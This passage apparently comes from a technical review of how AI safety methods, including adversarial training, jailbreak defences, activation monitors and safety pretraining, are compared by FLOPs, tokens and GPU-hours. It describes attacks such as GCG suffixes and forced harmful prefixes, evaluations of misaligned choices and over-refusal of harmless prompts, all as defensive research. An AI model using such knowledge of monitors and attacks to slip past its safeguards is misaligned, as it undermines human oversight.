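The formula leaves out fetching the parameters, on the assumption that a large batch of users shares that work. It also leaves out the arithmetic for reading the prompt, about 2Np. Leaving out the prompt is harmless for a short maths problem, but it would make a safety method that adds long instructions to every prompt look better than it should.

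An eFLOP total depends on the chip because of I, so eFLOPs lack some of the hardware independence that made FLOPs attractive. But the total doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's code, and readers can still calculate it from published figures.

The memory term changes comparisons between models because small models have large caches for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache, almost three times the size of the model, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache 1.18 times as large.

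Suppose each of these two models writes one answer of 8,192 tokens to a short prompt, on a chip with the H100's intensity of 295. Leaving out the arithmetic of attention, which is small here, the formula gives:

| Cost in trillions of FLOPs | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the parameters | 10 | 524 | 53 |
| Memory access, converted with I | 1,135 | 2,595 | 2.3 |
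| Total | 1,145 | 3,119 | 2.7 |

The small model could write 53 answers for every one from the large model if we count only the arithmetic done with the parameters, but fewer than three if we also count memory. Sadhukhan and colleagues state that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much as the parameters once an answer passes 4,096 tokens. The figures in the table give a ratio of about 115 for the small model but only 5 for the large one, so their range looks too high for large models.

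### What Kinetics found

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on programming problems and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each budget, they looked for the combination of model and number or length of answers that solved the most problems.

When compute was counted in FLOPs, the best way to reach high accuracy was to take many samples from small models, and every model size was the best choice at some budget. When it was counted in eFLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model with fewer samples did better, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Below 14 billion parameters, the best use of extra compute was a larger model. From that size on, it was more samples or longer reasoning. On Nvidia's B200 chip, choosing by eFLOPs was estimated to reach the same accuracy with as little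 as a third of the resources.

They illustrate the reversal with two models. Generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter model takes about as many FLOPs as generating 24,000 with the 4-billion-parameter model, which is enough for the smaller model to finish most of the tasks. In the memory-based count, the same 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only 9,000 from the smaller model.

Adding computation and memory access assumes that the chip does one after the other, but it can do some of both at once. Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only the larger of the two, as if the overlap were perfect. The result barely changed, with large models slightly further ahead.

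The 14-billion threshold is much less robust. It fell to 7 billion in a family of distilled DeepSeek models, apparently because the 7-billion model has an unusually small cache, 1.75 GB compared with 6 GB for the 14-billion model. Small models also became competitive again with sparse attention, where the model reads only the most relevant part of its cache. The analysis assumes a cloud provider with many users. On a single user's computer, fetching the parameters can dominate, and Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that smaller models may then be the better choice.

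*Kinetics* calculates resource use from the formula rather than timing each configuration on a running system. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) timed reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on up to four GPUs. Splitting the 14-billion-parameter model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each token took about 2.4 times as much GPU time for essentially the same arithmetic. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got slower. These timings confirm that FLOPs can be a poor guide to the GPU time long reasoning takes, but they don't test the ranking of model sizes in *Kinetics*.

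### What carries over to safety methods

None of these experiments measured safety. Their findings about compute should still carry over, since a model does the same work to generate a token whether it is doing algebra or refusing a request. Their findings about accuracy may not, because a 14-billion-parameter model might solve more maths problems with four samples than a 4-billion-parameter model does with forty, and still be no harder to jailbreak.

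In its sampling experiments, *Kinetics* also counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was right. A safety method that samples several answers has to pick the safe one, and *Kinetics* doesn't account for the compute this takes or the mistakes made in picking.

Despite those limits, the formula can compare two safety methods that the standard FLOP estimate treats as equal. In the earlier example, a model with 8 billion parameters writes eight answers of 500 tokens each, which takes 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The estimate is the same if the model instead writes one answer with 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Qwen3-8B has a cache of 4.5 GB per 32,000 tokens. With that cache and an intensity of 295, and leaving out the prompt, the eight short answers take 1.1 × 10¹⁴ eFLOPs and the long one takes 4.1 × 10¹⁴, almost four times as many. If a judge of the same size read all eight answers, the sampling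 method would still take less than half as many eFLOPs as the long reasoning.

A comparison matched on FLOPs probably favours methods that involve long reasoning, at least when the provider serves many users with a model that uses ordinary attention. The advantage should be largest over methods that mainly involve training or processing input, such as fine-tuning or a classifier that outputs a single score, because those keep the arithmetic units busy. The correction for memory is likely to be small for a defence that only adds a short refusal example to the prompt.

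### Choices that change a FLOP total

Two researchers can count the FLOPs of the same method and get very different totals. Most of the differences come from legitimate choices, but some are mistakes. For example, Fernandez and colleagues report multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is two FLOPs, so anyone who confuses the two units is off by a factor of two.

For mixture-of-experts models, such as the Switch Transformer, the FLOP count depends on whether researchers count all the parameters or only the active ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so counting them all would overstate its arithmetic tenfold. Sadhukhan and colleagues count active parameters, which is correct for FLOPs. But the provider still has to keep all 30 billion in memory, and the design doesn't shrink the cache. Measured by FLOPs, such a model therefore looks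 equivalent to an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, even though it needs much more memory.

Ehghaghi and colleagues leave attention out of their FLOP count, which makes little difference for short prompts. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the full count for generating one token. Apart from a small remainder, attention adds four FLOPs per layer, per head, per head dimension and per token of context. For LLaMA 2-13B, which has 40 layers and 40 heads of 128 dimensions, that adds 26% to the parameter FLOPs at a context of 8,192 tokens.

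Prompt caching can matter even more. *AVIS* (2026), a paper on sampling from models that take images and text, counts the shared prompt once and adds only the generated tokens for each sample. With a 2,000-token prompt and eight 250-token answers, the total is 4,000 tokens. Counting the prompt again for every answer gives 18,000, or 4.5 times as many. The lower figure is right if the software shares the prompt, and a paper should state whether it does.

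The same question arises for classifiers that check a conversation repeatedly as it grows. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) assumes that such classifiers can reuse 85% of their input from one check to the next. Without that reuse, reading the input would take almost seven times as many FLOPs. The assumption favors the classifiers over the method the paper proposes, so the paper's conclusion that the classifiers need far more FLOPs is more convincing.

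FLOP totals usually don't account for number precision. The H20 can do 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so an 8-bit operation can take half the time, yet both count as one FLOP. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their judge with its parameters compressed to four bits and counted its FLOPs with the same formula as everything else. That is reasonable, but the judge needs much less memory than one would expect from its FLOP count.

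Recomputation adds about a third to the FLOPs given by the standard training formula. Hardware measurements include these extra FLOPs but the formula doesn't, so researchers shouldn't compare one method's measured FLOPs with another's estimated FLOPs.

### Who pays for the main model's pass

The choice with the largest effect concerns detectors that read the main model's activations. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, SIREN, and compares it with guard models, which are separate language models that read a text and write a verdict such as "Safety: Unsafe". SIREN selects the activations most informative about harm from every layer of a language model and passes them to a small classifier. On Qwen3-4B, it has 14 million trainable parameters. Its average F1 score across seven benchmarks was 86.7, against 83.4 for a guard model built on the same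 base. F1 combines missed harms and false alarms.

Jiao and colleagues report that guard models need about four times as much compute as SIREN. They count one forward pass through the language model for SIREN and four for a guard, one for each token in its verdict. But SIREN's pass covers the whole input, 128 tokens in their calculation, while each of the guard's four passes covers only one token. The guard also has to process the input before it can generate anything.

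The formulas in the paper's appendix follow a different rule. They count only the small classifier for SIREN, because the main model has already computed the activations. For the guard they count the four tokens of the verdict, again without the 128 tokens of input. Applying the standard estimate to a model with 4 billion parameters, and assuming that all 14 million trainable parameters are in SIREN's classifier, gives these totals:

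| What the count includes | SIREN, billions of FLOPs | Guard, billions of FLOPs | Guard ÷ SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix formulas: classifier against four written tokens | 0.028 | 32 | about 1,100 |
| Each detector reads the input with its own pass | 1,024 | 1,056 | 1.03 |
| Main model's pass is free for SIREN, guard reads for itself | 0.028 | 1,056 | about 38,000 |

The guard's advantage or disadvantage depends almost entirely on whether the developer counts the FLOPs used to read 128 tokens. If they count only the compute that the method adds, the last row is right whenever Qwen3-4B is also the model that answers users, because it has to read the text anyway. The middle row is right if the developer runs Qwen3-4B only to monitor another model, for example one whose activations they can't access. SIREN then saves almost no FLOPs, although it may still save time because it doesn't have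 to write a verdict.

Other papers on activation-based detectors also leave out the main model's compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a probe with 12.6 million parameters on a model with 8 billion as effectively "free", and reports that the probe ran in under a millisecond while the model took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no added compute. Both conclusions are fair for a developer who runs the main model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* makes the convention clearer by labelling its totals as incremental FLOPs that exclude the main model's generation.

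The convention can also reverse a ranking. Jiao and colleagues combined SIREN detectors on three models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, which raised the average score to 87.7. They describe such combinations as still much more efficient than a single guard model. If one of the three models already answers users, only the other two need extra passes. When that model is Qwen3-4B, the extra passes take about 410 billion FLOPs for a 128-token input, well below the 1,056 billion for a guard with 4 billion parameters. If none of the three answers users, all three passes are extra and take about 1,430 billion FLOPs, 36% more than the guard.

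## Matching on training tokens, steps, passes or trained parameters

Suppose a lab wants to know which of two safety datasets makes a model more robust. It fine-tunes the same model on 10 million tokens from each, with the same software and batch size. Every token goes through the same forward pass, backward pass and update, so the two runs use the same FLOPs and take very nearly the same time. The lab can therefore match compute by matching tokens, without estimating FLOPs or time.

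A training step is one update of the weights, so equal steps mean equal tokens only if the batches are the same size and contain the same proportion of padding. Equal numbers of passes mean equal compute only if the model and input length are the same. The number of trained parameters measures how much of the model a method changes, not how much compute it uses.

All four counts can mislead when one method does extra work for each token.

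### The work behind one step of adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training searches for a disturbance that makes the model fail, then trains the model to withstand it.

He and colleagues compare four versions:

- **R2D2** searches for tokens to add to the prompt, keeps the attacks it finds in a pool, and trains the whole model on them.
- **Latent adversarial training (LAT)** disturbs the activations at one of the model's layers and trains the whole model.
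- **Continuous adversarial training (CAT)** disturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. It trains only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) and leaves the original weights frozen.
- **LAT-ReFT**, their own method, runs the search on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer.

By the standard estimates, each search step in CAT takes about 4NT FLOPs for a model with N parameters and a batch of T tokens, because the backward pass skips the gradients for the weights. A search of k steps therefore adds about 4kNT FLOPs per training step.

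The update runs both the original text and the disturbed text through the model, which takes 4NT. It then runs back through the frozen weights to reach the adapters, for another 4NT. The gradients for the adapters themselves add almost nothing. The total is

CAT: (4k + 8)NT

Plain fine-tuning of all the weights takes 6NT FLOPs. With ten search steps, CAT takes 48NT, eight times as much for the same text. A paper that trained one copy of a model with each method on the same 10 million tokens could truthfully call the comparison token-matched. If it matched on FLOPs instead, plain fine-tuning would get 80 million tokens to CAT's 10 million.

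These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained to classify film reviews. The attack is GCG, which uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the review.

| Method | Trained parameters | FLOPs per step (trillions) | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 100% | 3,750.4 | 58% |
| LAT | 100% | 167.0 | 2% |
| CAT | 0.56% | 184.5 | 8% |
| LAT-ReFT | 0.0066% | 139.8 | 15% |

Compared with LAT, CAT trains about 180 times fewer parameters but uses 10% more FLOPs. LAT-ReFT trains about 15,000 times fewer parameters than LAT but uses only 16% fewer FLOPs.

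Freezing weights saves so little compute because it removes only the work of computing those weights' gradients. In plain fine-tuning, that work is 2NT out of 6NT, so freezing saves at most a third if the backward pass still runs through the whole model. In LAT, it is 4NT out of about 43.5NT, because most of the compute goes to the search. LAT-ReFT saves a little more because its correction is at an early layer, where the backward pass can stop.

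The attack success rates are also less precise than the FLOP counts because He et al. attacked only 100 reviews. The gap between LAT and CAT is about six reviews.

### Eight search steps or ten

CAT takes 10% more FLOPs than LAT because He and colleagues gave CAT ten search steps and LAT eight. They count 7.5 billion parameters for this model and 512 tokens per example, so the formula gives 184.3 trillion FLOPs for CAT with ten steps, almost exactly the published figure. With eight steps, CAT would need 153.6 trillion, 8% less than LAT. LAT would need about 195 trillion with ten steps. CAT therefore takes fewer FLOPs than LAT if both use eight steps or both use ten, although nobody has shown that CAT would still hold the attack's success rate to 8% with a shorter search.

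The same check suggests that the table may overstate LAT-ReFT's compute. LAT-ReFT's slimmed-down copy of the model leaves out a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, which hold most of the parameters. With the published settings, the formula gives about 118 trillion FLOPs. The table's figure of 139.7 trillion is what the formula gives if the copy leaves out nothing, so it seems to omit this saving. If so, LAT-ReFT uses 29% fewer FLOPs than LAT on Llama, not 16%.

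He and colleagues also measured time and memory on two smaller models, this time with eight search steps for every method. The FLOPs for CAT below come from the formula with eight steps, and the other figures are theirs.

| Model | Method | FLOPs per step (trillions) | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 26.8 | 0.79 | 25.3 |
| | LAT | 28.6 | 0.65 | 25.4 |
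| | LAT-ReFT | 19.6 | 0.44 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CAT | 63.3 | 0.86 | 51.2 |
| | LAT | 66.4 | 0.65 | 56.4 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 39.2 | 0.57 | 14.8 |

CAT uses about 5% fewer FLOPs than LAT but takes 21% longer on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen. This reversal is tentative because each method ran in its own code and the timer did not cover exactly the same operations in each. LAT-ReFT is the fastest on both models, though on Qwen its percentage saving in time is much smaller than its saving in FLOPs.

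The number of trained parameters doesn't even predict memory use here, although training software stores extra numbers for each parameter it updates. CAT trains less than 1% of either model, yet it needs practically as much memory as LAT on Pythia and only 9% less on Qwen. Much of the rest of the memory probably holds activations kept for the backward pass. LAT-ReFT cuts memory by 57% on Pythia and 74% on Qwen. It is the only one of the three methods that would run in this setup on a single 24 GB GPU, regardless of FLOP counts.

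### Cost per step and total cost

These figures all measure compute per step, so they do not show what each method achieves with the same total compute. If two methods use the same compute per step but one needs twice as many steps to become equally robust, that method uses twice as much compute in total, and the table would not show the difference.

R2D2 is the clearest case, because it doesn't search for attacks at every step. Its Llama run had five rounds, each attacking 200 examples and then training the model for 200 steps. He et al. add up the compute for the attacks and spread it over the training examples. Training accounts for less than 3% of the total. If a lab trained for 400 steps per round on the same attacks, compute per step would fall by almost half, while the total would rise slightly.

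The ranking by safety also changes with the task. In another test, Pythia-1.4B had to tell whether two passwords matched, from prompts of only 12 to 20 tokens. GCG succeeded 4% of the time against R2D2, 52% against LAT-ReFT and 88% against LAT. R2D2's large search budget looks wasteful on the film reviews but may well be justified here.

### Counting forward and backward passes

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They counted passes when comparing R2D2 with CAT and with CAPO, a variant that trains the model to prefer a safe answer over a harmful one.

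| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to find one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per step | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per step | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Passes are a reasonable unit for a single attack. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes and half of CAT's are backward, but a backward pass for input gradients takes about as many FLOPs as a forward pass. The ratio of 128.5 between their pass counts should therefore also hold in FLOPs if the texts are equally long.

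The total is harder to interpret because the ratio depends on the unit. The paper's headline figure, that its methods need 299 times less compute than R2D2, is the ratio of R2D2's passes to CAPO's. The same table gives a ratio of 708 for CAT. Multiplying seconds per step by the number of steps gives about 36 days for R2D2 on one GPU, 42 minutes for CAT and 19 minutes for CAPO, so R2D2 takes about 1,250 times as long as CAT and 2,700 times as long as CAPO.

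R2D2 uses the most compute by any of these measures, but the order of the other two depends on the unit. CAPO needs more than twice as many passes as CAT but takes less than half the time. CAT averages fewer than five passes per training example, against 24 for CAPO, even though a step takes equally long in both. CAT's training data includes ordinary conversations that need no attack, which would lower its count. If these conversations are also longer than the harmful requests, each pass over them would take more time, and a count of passes would not reflect that.

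In figures from He and colleagues, who used a different R2D2 setup, R2D2 needs only about 20 times as much compute per step as CAT. A ratio like "299 times" applies to two particular configurations, so quoting it as a general fact about the methods is risky.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with one search step instead of ten. The model was about as robust, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness. By the formula for CAT, this change would cut compute from 48NT to 12NT. The two versions could train on the same tokens for the same number of steps and update the same parameters, so the reduction would show up only in a count of passes or in a unit such as FLOPs or time.

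### Adding safety data early or late in pretraining

Researchers also match on tokens when they study at what stage of training a model should see safety data. The model learns to predict the next token in every condition, so the training loop is the same. The work that a token count leaves out is mostly in preparing the text.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Another language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents, assessing their content against a written constitution. One model's training data included these comments throughout pretraining, while a second model's included them only in midtraining, the final stage. Both models were trained on the same tokens and then went through identical post-training, which turns a model into an assistant.

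The model that saw the comments early chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. The late model was equally or slightly more robust to jailbreaks.

The early and late models did not take equal GPU-hours to train. An ordinary pretraining run took 6,300 GPU-hours, including about 630 for the final stage. The late model replaced that stage with one that took 1,900, so its training took about 20% longer in total. The new stage took longer because each commented document had a whole training window to itself, with blanks filling the leftover space. Minder and colleagues point out that tighter packing would remove most of the extra time. Matching on GPU-hours would give the early model more training, so it would probably keep its lead on the dilemmas.

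For a developer who already has a model and a checkpoint from before the final stage, adding the comments late takes 1,900 GPU-hours, while adding them early requires a new run of 6,300 GPU-hours. Adding them early takes less compute if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway.

Both versions also need the comments, which make up only 0.55% of the training tokens but took about 13,000 GPU-hours to write, twice as many as the pretraining run. Minder and colleagues compare their method with ordinary pretraining on an equal number of tokens, but their method takes about three times as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hours spent on writing depend on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so they would be a smaller addition for a larger model. If a model took 30 times as many GPU-hours to train on the same text, writing the comments would add only about 7%.

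The developer could have used those hours to generate roughly 80 times as much post-training data, since generating the original data took about 160 GPU-hours. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in this data from 0% to 60% and found little effect on the dilemmas or the constitution questions. This suggests that more of the same data would not close the gap, but they kept the total number of examples fixed, so they didn't test this directly.

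### A small dose at the end

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a much smaller advantage for starting early. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. One model was trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread over the whole run. Another finished ordinary pretraining and then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. After the same post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of test scenarios and the second in 15.2%.

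The early model saw 11 times as many synthetic tokens, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of safety data constant. Late insertion looks far better per token of safety data. Each condition had only one training run, so a two-point gap could also be due to chance.

In GPU-hours, the answer again depends on whether the developer already has a finished model. Each full run took about 20,000 hours. At the same rate, an extra billion tokens take about 36 hours, and an extra 5.5 billion take about 200. A developer with a finished model would therefore choose between 36 hours and 20,000, for a difference of two points. If the developer has yet to start, the choice is between adding 36 hours and adding 200 to the roughly 20,000 they need anyway.

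The experiment is weaker evidence on whether safety data belongs in pretraining or in post-training. Every model received the same post-training, so the models with synthetic documents had more safety data in total. Tice and colleagues also note that their post-training examples mostly concerned misuse, while the tests concerned deception and power-seeking. A matched comparison would include models that received the same 500 million tokens in post-training instead.

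In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a fixed total of 600 billion tokens and varied when safety interventions began. Three models trained only on safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, then also on rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

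With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models. Starting at 0% was best in most tests with SafeBeam, a decoding method that keeps ten candidate continuations and drops those the model itself predicts will lead to harmful text.

Models trained on equal token totals can still differ in two ways. First, a model that starts on the safety data later reads less of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. If a lab has to produce the data itself, a later start also means less text to rewrite, so counting that work would strengthen the case for waiting when the model uses ordinary sampling. Second, SafeBeam uses compute after training to write up to ten continuations for each answer, and a training-token budget leaves out all of that compute. A lab that starts at 0% in order to use SafeBeam should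 count it separately for each query.

### What equal tokens mean for a filter

Filtering removes text, so researchers have to decide how to keep the token counts equal. They have used two defensible methods, each with a drawback. Tice and colleagues repeated documents that had passed the filter, so their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which only 453.5 billion were unique. Minder and colleagues left the harmful documents in the batches and switched off learning on them, so their filtered model processed as many tokens as the others but learned from about 5% fewer.

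The filter's own compute is also easy to overlook. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which supplied the data for Sam and colleagues, used a 7-billion-parameter language model to score documents for harm. Reading one token with that model takes about 14 billion FLOPs, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about 10 billion. If the classifier read the whole corpus, scoring the data took more compute than training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on it once. The *Deep Ignorance* filter added less than 1% to training compute, because it first used a list of terms to pick out suspect documents and because the model trained on the filtered data was larger.

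*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, can take little compute, and becomes more effective as models grow. It also reports signs that filtering and later refusal training reinforce each other. If so, the best use of a fixed budget may be to split it between the two, an option that comparing one against the other at equal tokens would not test.

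### Tokens with very different effects

Even if two stages use the same compute per token, a token in one can influence the model far more than a token in the other. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model to choose ships for trading runs. They midtrained it on 190 million tokens about a charter that puts certain rules above profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

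Next, they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that clearly favoured profit. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The paper gives the size of these examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the midtraining text was at least 2,000 times as long. Fine-tuning ran over its data two to four times, but midtraining still used several hundred times as many tokens. Converting to FLOPs would barely change this ratio, because a token takes at most about 50% more arithmetic when all the weights are trained than when most are frozen.

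The content of the training tokens also matters within a single stage. In another experiment, fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven rules. In the largest model, midtraining on text about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, compared with a control midtrained on the same number of unrelated tokens. Baines and colleagues then replaced the examples of models following those two rules with an equal number of tokens that only described such behaviour. The benefit shrank, even though the number of tokens, FLOPs and trained parameters stayed the same.

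## Matching on samples or generated tokens

Many defences that run at deployment make a model generate more text, so researchers often compare them by counting samples or generated tokens. Counting tokens accounts for answer length, but not for the size of the model generating the answers or the compute used by a second model to check them.

### Searching for a safe answer

*Saffron-1* tests defences against an attack that forces the model to begin its reply with ten tokens of a harmful answer. The model then writes up to 32 more tokens, and each defence searches for a safe continuation. Llama 3 8B writes the text, and Llama Guard 3 1B is the reward model, which scores the text's safety.

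- **Best-of-N sampling** writes N replies independently, scores each one once and returns the safest.
- **Beam search** builds several replies in parallel. At each step it scores a few possible next tokens for each reply and keeps the best.
- **Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS)** also builds replies step by step, but can look further ahead before it chooses.
- **Saffron-1** is a beam search with a modified reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call.

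Suppose three methods each end up with 32 candidate replies of 32 tokens. Best-of-32 calls the reward model 32 times, a beam search that tries four next tokens at every step calls it about 4,000 times, and Saffron-1 calls it about 1,000 times. Matching on samples or generated tokens would treat all three as equal in compute.

The paper instead counts the FLOPs of the writing model and the reward model together. It sets each method's parameters so that its average compute matches that of Best-of-32. These are the attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts:

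| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Plain sampling beat both established search methods, which use much of their compute on the reward model. To reach the same level of safety, an attack success rate of about 40%, Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion FLOPs and the strongest baseline needed about 190 trillion.

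Neither comparison includes the compute used to build the modified reward model. To train it, the researchers had Llama Guard score 4 million positions in a set of conversations. If each score took a separate pass over 128 tokens, the most they used from any conversation, the scoring and training would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Saffron-1 saves 130 trillion FLOPs per query, so it would make up for that compute after about 24,000 queries. That is a small number for a provider, but a model with a different tokenizer needs a new reward model.

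The paper is less convincing where it combines safety and compute into a single score:

efficiency = log(compute limit / compute used) / attack success rate

Trying four next tokens instead of two in beam search lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 56% but raised compute from 122 to 320 trillion FLOPs. With a limit of 500 trillion, the score falls from 1.80 to 0.80, and the paper concludes that more exploration makes the search less efficient. With a limit of 5,000 trillion, the score rises from 4.75 to 4.89, so more exploration looks slightly better. The ranking depends on this arbitrary limit, which is a good reason to compare methods at a fixed budget or a fixed level of safety instead.

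### Input tokens and output tokens

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens, time and energy that 11 jailbreak defences use on ordinary user queries. The table shows the averages per query for four of the defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column comes from a separate test on unsafe requests.

| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | Joules | Unsafe requests accepted |
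|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 | 3,005 | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 | 2,988 | 6.0% |
| Goal Prioritization | 811 | 493 | 12.4 | 3,092 | 25.6% |
| Self-Defend | 214 | 532 | 13.5 | 3,259 | 1.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 | 17,883 | 7.0% |

Llama Guard reads the answer and judges whether it is safe, which adds 722 input tokens and almost no output tokens. SmoothLLM has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt, which adds 337 input tokens and 2,512 output tokens. Llama Guard therefore adds more than twice as many input tokens as SmoothLLM, but only about a quarter as many tokens in total.

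SmoothLLM's input and output were both six times those of the undefended model, so it seems to have generated six complete answers per query. Latency and energy also rose about sixfold. The rise in latency suggests that the model generated the answers one after another. Zhang and colleagues warn that their absolute figures depend on batch size and other details of the setup.

The token counts also help explain a disagreement between two papers. Chen and colleagues, who proposed SafeEnd, reported that Goal Prioritization adds 7.5 seconds to a query, and described it as generating five candidate answers. In the table above, the method adds a long instruction to the prompt, generates slightly fewer tokens than the undefended model and takes no extra time. The two groups appear to have tested different procedures under the same name, which a reader could not have discovered from latency alone.

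The last column is a poor guide to what each defence achieves for its compute, because the unsafe requests were plain questions with no jailbreak. SmoothLLM's altered copies are meant to disrupt adversarial prompts, which this test didn't include. Self-Defend, in which the model examines the request before it answers, did best and added only 8% to latency. But it fully refused 17.2% of a set of harmless prompts with sensitive wording, compared with 4.8% for the undefended model.

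A count of added input can also miss the compute used to produce it. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a defence that analyses each request and adds a short safety report to the prompt. The report averages about 28 tokens in the simplest version of the defence. The paper's token table counts only the report's tokens, so it leaves out whatever the analysing model read and any other text it wrote. This matters most for the version in which an AI agent investigates the request.

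### Voting or checking

The clearest published reversal comes from mathematics. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing an answer after a model has generated several solutions to a problem. Majority voting returns the most common answer. The other method has a model write out a check of each solution, usually several times, and returns the solution with the best average score. A safety method that samples answers and has a model check them also uses compute for both generation and checking.

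Suppose a model with P parameters writes S solutions of T tokens each. It then checks every solution V times, and each check is λ times as long as a solution. At 2P FLOPs per token, the total is

2P(TS + λTSV) = 2PT × S(1 + λV)

The factor 2PT is the compute for one solution, so S(1 + λV) is the total compute measured in solutions. Voting needs no checks, so its total is S. In the main experiment, each solution got up to 32 checks, each twice as long as a solution, so a checked solution used up to 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times the compute of an unchecked one.

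Checking was more accurate than voting when both used the same number of solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition problems, it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, which made it look four times as efficient. But each checked solution took 65 times as much compute, so the total was about 16 times as high. Using fewer checks per solution narrows the gap, but Singhi and colleagues found that checking still needed about 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. Checking did better at large budgets, where further voting no longer helped. Its best result was 3.8% above voting's best and took 128 times the compute.

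λ is based on the length limits of 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check, not on measured lengths. If the checks were no longer than the solutions, the factor of 8 would fall to between 4 and 5.3, depending on the number of checks, but voting would still do better at small budgets.

The formula also leaves out the compute used for reading. A checker has to read the solution before assessing it, and reading a token takes about as many FLOPs as writing one. A checked solution therefore takes 66 units of compute instead of 65 if all 32 checks share one reading, and 97 if each check reads the solution again.

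With a 70-billion-parameter model, checking needed 4 times as much compute as voting to match its score, and with Qwen-2.5-7B it needed 64 times as much. On harder problems, checking eventually scored almost twice as high as voting, at 256 times the compute. A fine-tuned checker needed up to 16 times less compute than a model that was only prompted to check, but the formula doesn't include the one-time compute GPT-4o used to write the training examples.

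Researchers still match on samples or calls. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) gives each method the same number of generations per maths problem and treats verifier calls as the main use of compute. Counting calls is reasonable if each takes about the same compute, but checking one step of a solution may take much less than checking all of it.

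Many safety classifiers need far less compute than the checkers in this experiment because they output a score without writing anything. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that such a checker needs one forward pass per solution. If the checker is as large as the model that wrote the solution, reading the solution takes as much compute as writing it, so writing and checking a solution takes 2 times the compute of writing it alone, instead of 65 times. If the checker is one-eighth the size, like the reward model in *Saffron-1*, the total is about 1.1 times. With the compute needed for one solution and 32 written checks, a developer could sample 57 solutions and score them with the small checker.

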